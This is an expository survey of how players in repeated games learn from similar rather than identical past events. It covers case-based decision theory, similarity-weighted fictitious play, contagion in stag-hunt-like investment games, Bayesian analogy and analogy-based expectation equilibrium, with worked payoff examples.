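# Learning from similar past events in repeated games: theory and evidence

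## What a player can learn from in a repeated game

Game theory is the study of situations in which what one person gets depends on what others choose. People are unlikely to work out the right choices in such situations by thought alone, and the usual account is that they learn through practice, by playing, seeing what happens and adjusting. Economists have described this process in detail for people who face exactly the same game many times, but people rarely do so in daily life. A shopkeeper who sets prices this spring faces different rivals, costs and customers than last spring, so what she learned then comes from an event that only resembles the present one. Researchers who study learning from similar events examine which past events people draw on, what they learn from them, and whether they also learn from outcomes they only imagine or infer.

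### The games

The *stage game* is the game that players repeat, and each play of it is a *round*. A run of rounds against the same partner is a *match*, or repeated game. A laboratory session usually contains many matches, each with a new partner. To keep players from knowing which round is the last, experimenters often continue the match after each round with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces this method to Roth and Murnighan (1978).

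Other experimenters give every player a new partner in every round. Under this *random rematching*, players cannot form relationships, and only general experience carries over. According to Crawford's lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* (2013), the purpose is to rule out strategies that depend on meeting the same person again.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong break the idea into steps: players form beliefs about what others might do, choose the best response to those beliefs, and adjust both until they are consistent with each other. Learning is one explanation of how players make these adjustments.

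In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from an example in *Feature-weighted categorized play across symmetric games* (LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd, 2022). The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 0, 12 |
| **Defect** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

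A player earns more points by defecting whatever the partner does (12 against 7, or 4 against 0), so cooperation is a *dominated* action. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game, although both players would get 7 instead of 4 if they both cooperated. Now suppose that the game is repeated, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. If the chance of another round is always 0.8, a player who keeps cooperating expects 35 points over the match. A player who defects at once expects 28, from 12 in the first round and 4 in each of an average of four more rounds. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the match, and so is defection throughout.

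Lowering the 12 to a 5 for both players turns the dilemma into a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 7, 7 | 0, 5 |
| **Hare** | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

Here the best reply to stag is stag and the best reply to hare is hare, so the game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both players do best when both hunt stag, which makes that equilibrium *payoff-dominant*. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) follows Harsanyi and Selten in defining the *risk-dominant* action as the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag earns 3.5 on average and hare earns 4.5, so hare is risk-dominant.

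A finer measure is the highest probability of meeting a hare hunter at which stag is still worth choosing. With these payoffs, it is 1/3. If a player hunting hare while the other hunts stag got 1 instead of 5, it would be 0.6, and stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

Dal Bó and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma contains a stag hunt, in which each player chooses between the two plans above, conditional cooperation and permanent defection. Two cooperators expect 35 points each and two defectors 20. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator expects 16 and the defector 28. Cooperation is then the better plan as long as the chance that the partner is a defector stays below 7 in 11, about 64 per cent. The rules don't fix that chance, so a player has to estimate it. The obvious evidence is how earlier partners played, even though none of them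 is in the present match.

### Two standard accounts of learning

*Reinforcement learning* means repeating actions in proportion to their past payoffs. *Belief learning* means predicting other players' actions from what they have done before and choosing the best reply to that prediction.

Reinforcement and belief learning can lead the same player towards opposite choices. Suppose a player has played ten rounds of the stag hunt above with random rematching. In five rounds she chose stag, met four stag hunters and one hare hunter, and earned 28 points. In the other five she chose hare, met two stag hunters and three hare hunters, and earned 22. If she learns by reinforcement, she will choose stag with probability 28/50, or 56 per cent. If she learns by belief, she will choose hare, because four of her ten partners hunted hare, more than the one third above which hare has the higher expected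 payoff.

A reinforcement learner doesn't need to know the payoff table, or even that she has a partner, whereas a belief learner needs to know the table and see what partners do. Some models combine the two kinds of learning, the best known being Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction model.

The classic form of belief learning is *fictitious play*, which Brown introduced in 1951. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), players in this model wrongly assume that the opponent's strategy is fixed and estimate it from the history of play. In the standard version, every past round counts equally. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) also covers a variant that gives recent rounds more weight. The weight depends on a round's age, not on how closely it resembles the present round.

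Both accounts assume that every round is the same game, in which case no such weight is needed. Each learner keeps a tally, and the total is meaningful only if every entry comes from the same game. Suppose the lone hare hunter's payoff drops from 5 to 1 after the tenth round. The reinforcement learner still favours stag by 28 to 22, although ten of the points for hare were earned at the old payoff. The belief learner can at least recalculate, and a 40 per cent chance of meeting a hare hunter now favours stag. But that 40 per cent describes what the other players did under the old payoffs, and they have seen the new ones too. Renaming the actions does even more damage. Mengel and Sciubba (2010) point out in *Extrapolation in Games of Coordination and Dominance Solvable Games* that both kinds of learner would then have to start again, though the game is unchanged.

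### The objection

This matters because economists rely on learning to justify equilibrium. If people reach equilibrium by correcting their mistakes, the justification holds only where they can correct them. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) open *Coordination and Transfer* with a 1990 passage by the economist David Kreps, who wrote that if relevant experience means only experience of the identical game in identical circumstances, the learning story goes "very little distance outside the laboratory". Kreps still saw promise in learning. In a book chapter from the same year, *Bounded Rationality and Retrospection*, Kreps (1990) blamed many of game theory's weaknesses on its hyper-rational, farsighted individuals and expected progress from models of people who look back and adapt.

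Vincent Crawford observed in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* (2001), which introduced a journal symposium published in 2002, that almost all work on learning had concerned a single fixed game whose past plays were perfect analogies for the present one, and that "real analogies are seldom this perfect". Crawford added that players who learn from merely similar games must interpret their experience through general principles, and that the leading principles in game theory seemed too complex to describe what people do. Twenty years later, LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd quoted Crawford's remark and judged that it still held.

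One reply is that nobody ever took the assumption of an identical game literally. In *Learning by Similarity in Coordination Problems*, Steiner and Stewart (2007) say the standard models tacitly assume that players extrapolate from similar earlier interactions. That is a fair reading, but the models still don't specify which interactions are similar enough to count.

Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, takes the objection further by arguing that, strictly speaking, no economic environment ever recurs in exactly the same conditions, so people have to pool evidence from different sources. On this view, even situations repeated in a laboratory only closely resemble one another, and the open question is how people pool the evidence. Theorists have given two main answers. One is a similarity function, which weights each past situation by its resemblance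 to the present one. The other is a set of analogy classes, within which a player treats all situations alike.

### Four kinds of similar event

The event most similar to an identical one is the same game with a new partner. The payoffs, the actions and their names stay the same, so the player has to infer only that this stranger will behave like earlier strangers. A cooperator needs this estimate at the start of each new match.

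A player can also learn from rounds of the same game with different payoffs. In Steiner and Stewart's main example, two players decide whether to invest. Staying out always pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests, and θ − 1 if not. θ is drawn anew each round from a continuous range, so no value repeats, and a player who faces θ = 0.60 can learn only from rounds with similar values, such as 0.57 or 0.64. When θ is between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria, as a stag hunt does. When θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other player does, and when it is below 0, staying out is.

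Similar payoffs can therefore mislead a player because, as Mengel and Sciubba point out, two games with nearly the same payoffs may be very different strategically. In the stag hunt table above, raising the lone hare hunter's payoff to 6.9 leaves the game a stag hunt, but raising it to 7.1 makes it a prisoner's dilemma, in which joint stag hunting is no longer an equilibrium.

A different game may have different actions, a different number of players and different equilibria. Cooper and Van Huyck call two games structurally similar when they share features such as the number of actions or the location of the equilibria, but they concede that the field has no clear metric for this similarity. They also distinguish *transfer*, which is applying what was learned in one game to another, from *spillover*, which is the effect of one game on another that the same people play at the same time.

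A lesson that holds in one game can fail in another. If a player correctly believes that 80 per cent of people will aim for the best joint outcome, the chance that their partner in a stag hunt will do so is 80 per cent. In an eight-person game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, all seven others must do so, and the chance of that is 0.8 to the seventh power, about 21 per cent.

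A player can also learn from what an action they didn't take would have earned, called its *foregone payoff*. A player who chose hare and knows the payoff table can work out the foregone payoff of stag. If they earned 5, their partner hunted stag, so stag would have paid 7. In the investment game, a player who stays out can't work out the foregone payoff from their own result, because staying out pays 0 whatever the other player does. A player who starts out pessimistic could therefore stay out forever and never discover the mistake. To avoid this, Steiner and Stewart assume that players learn what investing would have paid even when they stayed out. They justify this by noting that the outcome may be public, as when the press reports how an attack on a currency went, or that players may sometimes invest by accident or as an experiment.

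### What carries over, and how evidence can separate it

Mengel and Sciubba classify lessons by content. A player may carry over an action that succeeded before, a belief about the people she plays with, such as that they are cautious, or a principle about how games of some type work. Cooper and Van Huyck divide the principles into strategic ones, such as never choosing a dominated action, and ones that help players settle on one equilibrium among several, such as aiming for the payoff-dominant outcome.

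It is hard to tell from choices in one unchanging game whether players have learned a habit, something about each other or a general principle. A group that always hunts stag may be repeating a rewarding action, trusting the people in the room or following a rule about joint payoffs. Changing the game or the players helps to distinguish these explanations. A habit should carry over to a new game that has an action with the same name, even if that action is a poor choice there. Knowledge of the other players should help in any later game with the same people, while knowledge of a principle should help only where the principle applies.

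When a session has many matches of one stage game, only the partner changes between matches, so experimenters can isolate how experience with one person affects the opening move against another. In a long series of similar games, they can vary the payoffs and shuffle the labels in every round so that repeating an earlier choice does not help. Any convention that still emerges must be based on some more general feature of the games. Experimenters can also vary the feedback to learn what information players need before they treat different games as similar.

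To measure transfer to a different game, researchers need a control group that plays only the second game. A group whose first game was strategically unlike the second also helps, because players should carry beliefs about other people into an unlike game but not a principle learned from the first. Records of choices across many games let researchers estimate which past rounds influenced the current choice, and therefore what players treat as similar.

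Experimenters can show some players what they would have earned from actions they did not take, hide this from others, and compare the groups. If players get no feedback at all, any improvement over repetitions has to come from reasoning or from growing familiarity with the task. Brown described this kind of reasoning before these experiments, when he first presented fictitious play as a thinking process that a player could go through alone.

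Data from outside the laboratory address Kreps's objection most directly, because nobody has arranged for the game to repeat. They are also the hardest to interpret, because predictions in game theory depend heavily on the details of the game and, as Crawford warned, field researchers can seldom observe those details precisely or control them.

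## Models that weight past cases by similarity

The best-known rule for deciding how much a past event should count is the case-based decision theory of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1995). They wrote it for one person choosing under uncertainty, with no other player involved, and had in mind decisions for which nobody can list all the possible outcomes beforehand. Their later book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, gives the example of a couple hiring a nanny. The couple can't foresee everything that might go wrong with each candidate, let alone attach a probability to it, so they ask for references and trust those from families like their own most.

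### Scoring an action by its past results

A *case* is a remembered triple: a problem that someone faced, the action they took and the result. A person's memory is a set of cases, including any that she has only heard about. Her *similarity function* s(p, q) gives a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the past problem q resembles the present problem p, and u(r) is the utility of the result r. She scores each action a by

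U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r),

where the sum runs over the cases in which someone took action a. She then takes the action with the highest score. An action with no cases scores zero.

Stag hunts like those Rankin and colleagues used in a long laboratory series can illustrate the formula. Stag pays 1 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if not. Hare always pays x, which changes from game to game. Suppose x is now 0.6, the player remembers three earlier games, and similarity falls with the difference in x according to s = exp(−5 × difference).

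| x in the past game | Action taken | Payoff | Similarity to x = 0.6 | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Stag | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Stag | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Hare | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Hare scores 0.42 and stag scores 0.14. If the player weighted all three cases equally, stag would score 1 and hare 0.7. Her one success with stag came in a game where hare had a very low payoff, so the similarity function gives it little weight.

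If all past cases get equal weight, the scores are the running totals of a reinforcement learner. But a case-based player always takes the action with the higher total, while a reinforcement learner chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. Like a reinforcement learner, she judges hare only by its past payoffs, even if she knows that its payoff is now 0.6.

### Aspirations, sums and averages

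In most theories of choice, adding the same constant to every utility does not change the decision. Here it can, because some actions have been taken in more past cases than others. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore give the zero point a meaning. They call it the *aspiration level*, the payoff above which a result counts as good and below which it counts as bad. If H is the aspiration level, each case contributes s × (payoff − H), where s is its similarity to the current situation.

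Gilboa and Schmeidler illustrate this with an action that has paid 1 on ten occasions and another that has paid 4 on two, all in equally similar problems. With an aspiration level of 0, the first action scores 10 and the second scores 8. With an aspiration level of 2, the first scores −10 and the second scores 4. In the stag hunt example with equal weights, hare likewise overtakes stag once the aspiration level passes 0.3, because stag's failure now counts against it. With the similarity weights, hare scores higher than stag at any aspiration level of 0 or above.

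A player with a low aspiration level may stop looking for something better. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) shows that if some actions reach the level, the player chooses only among those and never tries the rest. Suppose a player with an aspiration level of 0 hunts hare in her first game. Hare yields a positive payoff while stag still scores zero, so she will always hunt hare, whatever her partners do. If her aspiration level rises with experience, she may try stag. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove in their book that, when the same problem keeps recurring, suitably adjusting the aspiration level leads the player to the best action in the long run.

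An alternative is to divide each action's score by the total similarity of its cases, which turns the sum into a weighted average. In the stag hunt example, stag then averages 0.18 and hare 0.7. With equal weights, stag averages 0.5 and hare still averages 0.7, so hare scores higher either way. The reversal under the summed form was therefore partly due to stag having two cases and hare only one.

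Averaging also has a defect. If the player's memory did not include the failure at x = 0.5, stag would have a single case, the success at x = 0.2. Its average would then be 1, which beats hare, however slight the similarity between that case and the present problem. If the similarity fell to zero, the score would jump from 1 to 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler find averages more plausible when very similar problems recur often, and sums more plausible when memory holds only problems distantly related to the present one. They regard the sum as the primary formula, partly because their result about finding the best action in the long run fails for the average.

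Neither version accounts for what the player can work out about actions she did not take. Gilboa and Schmeidler address this by letting her add hypothetical cases. In their example, a driver who takes road A to the airport and learns on the way that road B is closed can store "road B, arrived late" as though it had happened. In the stag hunt, a player who hunted hare at x = 0.7 and saw her partner hunt stag could store a hypothetical success for stag at x = 0.7. This raises stag's score from 0.14 to 0.74, above hare's 0.42. However, if she also stores what hare would have earned in the two games where she hunted stag, hare again scores higher, 0.755 to 0.742. The theory's predictions therefore depend heavily on how much people learn from such hypothetical results.

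### Similarity as distance and as shared features

The formula does not specify what makes two problems similar. Psychologists have given two classic answers. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that when a response has worked for one stimulus, the chance that a person or animal will respond the same way to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the two in a psychological space. Researchers infer this space from which stimuli people confuse and how similar they judge them to be. Shepard's explanation was that a learner who finds that one stimulus has some consequence can suppose that it belongs to a region of stimuli with the same consequence, without knowing the region's size or position. The further away a second stimulus lies, the less likely it is to fall in that region.

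The exponential function in the stag hunt example follows Shepard, but its decay rate of 5 is arbitrary. With a rate of 1, stag would score 0.67 and hare 0.63, so the player would hunt stag. Two people who both measure similarity by distance can still choose differently because one generalises more widely.

Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity is often not a distance, which is the same in both directions. In his *contrast model*, two things are more similar the more features they share and less similar the more features each has that the other lacks. The two sets of distinctive features can carry different weights, so one thing can be more similar to a second than the second is to the first. People in Tversky's studies, for example, judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

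In a game, the relevant features might be the names of the actions, the number of equilibria or whether an action is dominated. A player who attends only to the number of equilibria would treat the stag hunts at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 as fully alike, weight them equally and hunt stag at 0.6. A player who attends to risk dominance would group 0.6 with 0.7, where hare is also the safer bet, rather than with 0.2, where stag is, and would hunt hare. Features also allow similarity to change abruptly. In the investment game from Steiner and Stewart, values of θ just below and just above 1 are close in distance, but investing is a dominant action only above 1.

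Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory is compatible with both views. Their similarity function can be asymmetric, and it represents both the chance of recalling a case and a judgement of how similar the case is. They also extend the function from problems to pairs of problem and action. They note that driving on the left in New York is more like driving on the right in London than driving on the left in London. A further extension compares whole cases, including their results. A seller who fails to sell at $10 can be sure that $12 would have failed too, but a seller who succeeds at $10 learns much less about whether $12 would have worked.

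In principle, an observer can infer a person's similarity function from her choices, much as economists infer subjective probabilities. This makes the theory testable but also easy to fit. When American politicians debated military intervention in Bosnia in the 1990s, supporters cited the Gulf War and opponents cited Vietnam, and different similarity functions can explain both positions. The theory predicts a choice only once someone has specified the similarity function, so economists have fitted such functions to laboratory choices.

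### Weighting what other players did

In a game, a player can use similarity to predict opponents' actions instead of payoffs. *Fictitious Play By Cases* (LiCalzi, 1995) adapts fictitious play so that the player forms a belief from what opponents did in similar past games and chooses the best reply in the game she now faces.

In the stag hunt example, suppose the player also saw her partner at x = 0.7 hunt stag, so that two of her three partners have hunted stag. Ordinary fictitious play gives stag an expected payoff of 0.67, more than the certain 0.6 from hare. Weighting her partners by similarity lowers the share of stag hunters to 0.55, which makes hare better. Unlike the case-based player, this player draws only her beliefs from the past, so she uses the true value of hare in the present game.

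Steiner and Stewart (2008), in *Contagion through learning*, place LiCalzi's model in a group that typically sorts games into classes, so that two games are either similar or not. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, studied a related procedure in which a player facing an unknown process assigns each observation to a category and runs a slightly randomised fictitious play within each one. Over time, she earns almost as much as if she had known from the start how often each outcome occurs in each category. This benchmark depends on the categories, so a player who chooses them badly may still do poorly.

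Steiner and Stewart cite Billot and colleagues (2005), who give axioms under which a person estimates the probability of an outcome as its frequency in past cases, with each case weighted by its similarity to the present one. This is the belief-based counterpart of the averaged formula.

### How one way of playing spreads

Similarity weights affect the behavior a group of players settles into, as well as each player's next choice. Steiner and Stewart proved this for the investment game, where staying out pays 0 and investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. The value of θ varies by round, and both players see it before they choose. Each player estimates the payoff from investing by averaging what it paid, or would have paid, in past rounds, giving more weight to rounds where θ was close to its current value. The player invests if the estimate is positive.

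As an example, suppose that all values of θ in the relevant range are equally common, and that a player gives equal weight to every past round in which θ was within 0.1 of its present value and ignores the rest. Steiner and Stewart use a similar rule in the working-paper version.

Both players learn to invest when θ is above 1, where investing is dominant. At θ = 0.95, the past rounds that count as similar had values of θ between 0.85 and 1.05. In a quarter of them θ was above 1, where the other player now invests. Even if the other player never invested in the remaining three quarters, the average payoff from investing would have been 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so both players learn to invest at 0.95 too. The same calculation gives a positive estimated payoff for every θ above about 0.917.

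That value becomes the new border, and the argument repeats. Players at 0.88 now have neighbouring games in which the other player reliably invests, so the border moves down to 0.847, then to 0.789. After nine steps it is below 0.6. A player at θ = 0.6 compares it only with games between 0.5 and 0.7, none of which has an obvious answer, yet she invests because a chain of neighbouring games connects them to games with an obvious answer. She still remembers rounds from before the other player learned to invest, but later rounds eventually outnumber them so heavily that they no longer affect her choice.

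The border can't pass 0.5, because there half the weight falls on games where the other player invests and half on games where she doesn't, so the average payoff from investing is exactly zero. Staying out spreads upwards in the same way from the games below 0, where it is the obvious choice, and also stops at 0.5. Players therefore end up investing above 0.5 and staying out below it, whatever they believed at the start.

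If θ stayed at 0.6 in every round, the model would reduce to ordinary fictitious play, and the players' starting point would determine the outcome. Two players who began by staying out would stay out forever. When θ varies across rounds, only one of the two equilibria remains.

On both sides of the border, players learn to play the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when both would earn more in the other equilibrium. At θ = 0.4, each would earn 0.4 if both invested, but they learn to stay out and earn nothing.

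A lopsided similarity function moves the border. If players put 70 per cent of the weight on games with a higher θ than the present one, the border settles at 0.3, and they reach the better equilibrium more often. Steiner and Stewart call such a function more optimistic. This makes prediction difficult, because outside observers seldom know the function's shape. Some predictions hold for any shape, however. For example, a change that makes investing less attractive at every θ always raises the border.

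Steiner and Stewart's general theorem covers many other games. In the long run, players act as though each of them saw θ with some error and believed that everyone else saw it exactly. This belief represents averaging over neighbouring games mathematically, and players in the model don't actually hold it. Theorists can use it to find where learning leads by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies in an artificial game.

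The stand-in also links the result to *global games*, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993. In a global game, each player actually sees θ with a small private error, and players who reason carefully about one another's errors also arrive at a single border. For two players with symmetric similarity functions, the borders coincide. With more players they can differ. Suppose investing pays each of three players θ if all three invest and θ − 1 otherwise. Learning by similarity puts the border at 1/2, because a player at the border gives equal weight to past games in which both others invested and past games in which neither did. In the global game, a player at the border considers it equally likely that zero, one or two of the others will invest, which puts the border at 2/3.

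Experiments have not settled which account is right. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested how the border moves when the safe option or the number of players changes, and the results matched the predictions of global games. Steiner and Stewart point out that their model predicts the border will move in the same directions.

The most important assumption behind contagion is that games with an obvious answer occur at both ends of the range, because contagion starts from them. Argenziano and Gilboa (2005) studied similarity-based learning with a finite number of situations and found that historical accidents decide the outcome when such games are rare.

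The chain must also have no gap. If every player gives zero weight to cases on the other side of some value of θ, no habit of play can spread past that value. Jehiel's analogy classes create such gaps, although a habit can still spread past them if players draw their boundaries in different places. Steiner and Stewart defend smooth similarity by arguing that players may not know exactly where one kind of game ends and another begins, especially when they don't know each other's payoffs.

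Players also need enough feedback. They have enough if they see what others did and know their own payoffs, or if they learn the payoff they would have got from investing. Without this information, contagion still occurs in these games if players always take the dominant action in some of the games that have one.

The result also requires players to learn only from closely similar games and to remember for a long time. If they draw on a broader range of games, there may be a middle band of games where both ways of playing can persist. The proofs assume that players weight old rounds the same as new ones and that the similarity function stays fixed. Steiner and Stewart expect the result to hold in most rounds if players forget slowly. Hans Carlsson's simulations, in which players had limited memory, support this except in games close to the border, where play kept switching.

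Carlsson's simulations took hundreds of rounds to approach the predicted border when everyone began with the same action, and fewer when early play was mixed. Traders in a market get through that many rounds quickly, but a laboratory session often ends sooner, so the theorem predicts the direction of change better than it predicts play at the end of an experiment.

### What a Bayesian learner would do

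A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the hypotheses she considers possible, and revises them by Bayes's rule as evidence arrives. She needs no separate similarity function, because her prior already determines how much she learns about one kind of event from another.

In 1938, the statistician Bruno de Finetti described the relevant condition, which he called *partial exchangeability*. The learner sorts events into types and considers the order of events within each type uninformative. De Finetti showed that, for sequences that could go on forever, her probabilities are then the same as if each type had a fixed but unknown chance and she had a joint prior over those chances. Fictitious play corresponds to the special case with a single type.

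Suppose the two types are stag hunts with x = 0.2 and x = 0.6. The learner thinks she is equally likely to be among trusting people, 80 per cent of whom hunt stag in either game, or cautious people, 20 per cent of whom do. After she meets one stag hunter at x = 0.2, the probability that the people are trusting rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the probability that her next partner at x = 0.6 will hunt stag rises from 50 to 68 per cent. If she had thought the rates of stag hunting in the two games were unrelated, the latter probability would have stayed at 50 per cent. With a different prior, stag hunting in one game could be evidence against it in the other. The basic case-based formula rules this out because it forbids negative similarity.

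The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to derive such predictions from logic and ran into a difficulty known as the problem of analogy. In his best-known system, the probability of an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred, the total number of observations and constants set beforehand. Suppose players in a game choose an effort from 1 to 7, and a learner who starts with equal probabilities has seen five players choose 6. With a standard choice of the constants, she expects the next player to choose 6 with probability one half, and 7 and 1 with probability one twelfth each. Most people would think 7 much more likely than 1, but the system cannot take into account that 7 is close to 6.

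Carnap and others later added terms for analogy, though often without a deeper justification. Simon Huttegger's *Analogical Predictive Probabilities* (2019) starts from explicit assumptions about the learner's probabilities, in the tradition of de Finetti, and derives rules in which observing one type of event affects predictions about another. Such derivations show that learning from similar events can be rational, but they don't determine which events are similar or how much weight each should get. Two coherent learners with different priors can still disagree about whether someone hunting stag at x = 0.2 is evidence about play at x = 0.6.

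As a Bayesian learner gathers direct evidence about one type of game, she should rely less on evidence from other types, unless her prior excludes the truth. Similarly, statisticians who estimate a curve by averaging over neighbouring points usually narrow the neighbourhood as their data grow. A player with a fixed similarity function never makes this adjustment. Steiner and Stewart note that the main axioms behind case-based choice and similarity-weighted beliefs rule out learning the similarity function.

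De Finetti's condition is also hard to satisfy in games, because the other players are learning at the same time. A partner's choice in round 50 therefore isn't the same kind of evidence as one in round 1, and the order of events carries information.

*Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) combines prediction from similar past cases with Bayesian reasoning about theories. The agent measures the support for an outcome by adding the similarity of past cases in which it occurred to the probability that each of her theories gives it, weighted by her confidence in that theory. After each new result, she stores it as a case and multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that result. If she puts no weight on cases, she is an ordinary Bayesian. The support from cases need not grow in proportion to their number, so a second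 hundred identical results can add much less than the first hundred.

The model's motivating example is the New York Stock Exchange, which closed for several days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A prominent analyst predicted that the Dow Jones index would fall 7 per cent when trading resumed, based on falls after earlier attacks such as Pearl Harbor, and was close to right. A week before, the same analyst would presumably have used general theories of the market, but under all of them such an event was very unlikely. In the model, an event like this shifts a person from theories to cases. Suppose the theories together carry a weight of 1 and similar cases a weight of 0.5, and then something happens to which every theory gave a probability of 5 per cent. The theories' weight drops to 0.05, a tenth of the weight on cases. Conversely, a person facing a problem unlike anything in memory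 has only her theories to go on.

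## Models that group situations into categories

A similarity-weighted learner has to judge how closely each past situation resembles the present one. A simpler method is to sort situations into a few groups and keep one set of statistics for each group. Philippe Jehiel based a solution concept, the *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, on this idea in 2005, and has since given it a single definition that covers simultaneous games, multi-stage games and games with private information.

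### The definition and an example

Each player has an *analogy partition*, which groups all the situations in which other people move. Each situation belongs to exactly one group, called an *analogy class*. All situations in a class must have the same available actions, so that a player can count how often people took each action.

The player knows how often others choose each action in the class as a whole, and nothing finer. She expects them to behave that way in every situation in the class, and she chooses the best reply to that expectation. Her expectation must also be *consistent*, meaning that it equals the true average. Suppose the class contains several simultaneous games, game ω comes up with frequency p(ω), and the opponent chooses action a in it with probability σ(a | ω). The expectation for a is then

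β(a) = Σ p(ω) × σ(a | ω) / Σ p(ω),

where both sums run over the games in the class. In equilibrium, every player's choices are best replies to consistent expectations. If every class holds a single situation, expectations are correct everywhere and the concept reduces to a standard equilibrium.

Suppose a player chooses U or D in each of two games. In both, U gives a payoff of 3 if the opponent plays A and 0 if the opponent plays B, while D always gives 2. The opponent always plays A in game 1 and always plays B in game 2. If the games are equally frequent and the player puts them in one class, she expects A half the time, which is correct on average for the class but wrong for each game. She therefore expects 1.5 from U and chooses D in both games. In game 1 she earns 2, when U would have given her 3.

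If game 1 makes up more than two thirds of the rounds, U seems to be worth more than 2, and she no longer makes the mistake in game 1. But she now plays U in game 2 as well, where she earns 0 rather than 2. When game 1 makes up 70 per cent of the rounds, she averages 2.1 points a round, against 2.7 for someone who treats the games separately. Jehiel considers it a central feature of the concept that behaviour in frequent situations affects what people expect in rare ones.

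A player who knew the opponent's payoffs might avoid the error, for instance by seeing that A was the opponent's dominant action in game 1. The concept suits people who know their own payoffs and some summary of past play, but who don't know or don't think about what others want. Jehiel assumes that they expect the same behaviour throughout a class, and defends this as the simplest account that fits what they know.

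In games with several stages, a player's own choices affect which situations enter the average they use to predict others' behavior. Suppose a first mover goes left or right, and a second mover sees this and always does the opposite. The first mover earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and groups the second mover's situations after left and after right into one category. If first movers always go left, second movers always go right, so going right looks like a sure match. Likewise, if first movers always go right, going left looks like a sure match. The only steady state is for first movers to split evenly between the two. They know how often second movers go each way, but don't see that the second mover's choice depends on their own.

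### Where the classes come from

Jehiel interprets the partition in several ways. In one, players receive only coarse feedback. For example, a new bidder may learn the distribution of past bids but not who made each bid, and so has to group all the bidders together. The steady state then describes a population in which many people each play once after seeing a summary of earlier play, and their choices enter the summary that later people see. Huck, Jehiel and Rutter tested this interpretation in the laboratory by controlling the summaries.

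On a second interpretation, the classes reflect what a person notices. A person who notices which group someone belongs to, but not the circumstances, will pool everything members of that group do. This reproduces the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and neglect their situation.

Alternatively, the player may have all the data and simplify them to make learning easier. Jehiel acknowledges that this interpretation still lacks a full theory of which simplification people choose.

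Without such a theory, a modeler can choose the partition as freely as the similarity function in case-based models. In the example above, one partition predicts D in game 1 and the other predicts U, so an economist who picks the partition after seeing the choices can explain either. This problem is smallest under the coarse-feedback interpretation, because researchers can often observe what information people received. The other interpretations need an account of how the classes form, and there are now three main accounts.

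### Classes that survive because they pay

In *Learning across games* (Mengel, 2012), two players face a randomly drawn game each round and learn which games to group together while they learn how to play. In Mengel's 2008 working paper of the same title, players use reinforcement learning to choose first a partition, which sorts the games into classes, and then an action for the class that contains the current game. Partitions with more classes carry a slightly larger penalty, because telling games apart takes effort. In the long run, this process behaves like an evolutionary one in which higher-earning partitions and actions spread through a population.

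Mengel's player acts the same way in every game in a class, whereas Jehiel's player expects her opponents to behave the same way throughout a class but can act differently in each game because she knows her payoffs in each.

In the example with U and D, distinguishing the two equally frequent games raises the average payoff from 2 to 2.5. The player in Mengel's model would therefore learn to distinguish them unless doing so cost her more than half a point a round. More generally, Mengel proves that when these costs are small, any stable outcome is close to a Nash equilibrium in every game, because players would learn to avoid larger mistakes.

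The costs can still determine which equilibrium players reach. Consider three games, each with two actions:

- In the first, both players earn 2 if their actions match and 1 if not.
- In the second, both earn 2 if their actions differ and 1 if they match.
- In the third, one player earns 2 from a match and the other earns 2 from a mismatch, and the loser gets 1.

People who learned each game separately would coordinate in the first two and choose at random in the third. Mengel shows that any positive cost leaves only one stable outcome, in which both players treat all three games as one and choose each action half the time. They average 1.5 even in the games where they could both earn 2. This holds even if the third game is very rare, as long as each of the first two makes up less than half the rounds.

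This is because one player in the lumped game gains on balance from matching and the other from mismatching, so both end up choosing at random. Once the opponent chooses at random in every game, a player who tells the games apart earns no more than one who doesn't, and the effort lowers her payoff. The result holds only if this loss outweighs the random experimentation in the learning process, and it describes where play settles after a very long time.

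The model also predicts that, if costs are small, players learn to separate all the games exactly when no two games have equilibria that share an action. How similar the payoffs are doesn't matter. In one of Mengel's examples, the row player's payoffs are identical in two games, yet she always learns to separate them because the column player's best action differs. But she can group one of them with a third game that has very different payoffs.

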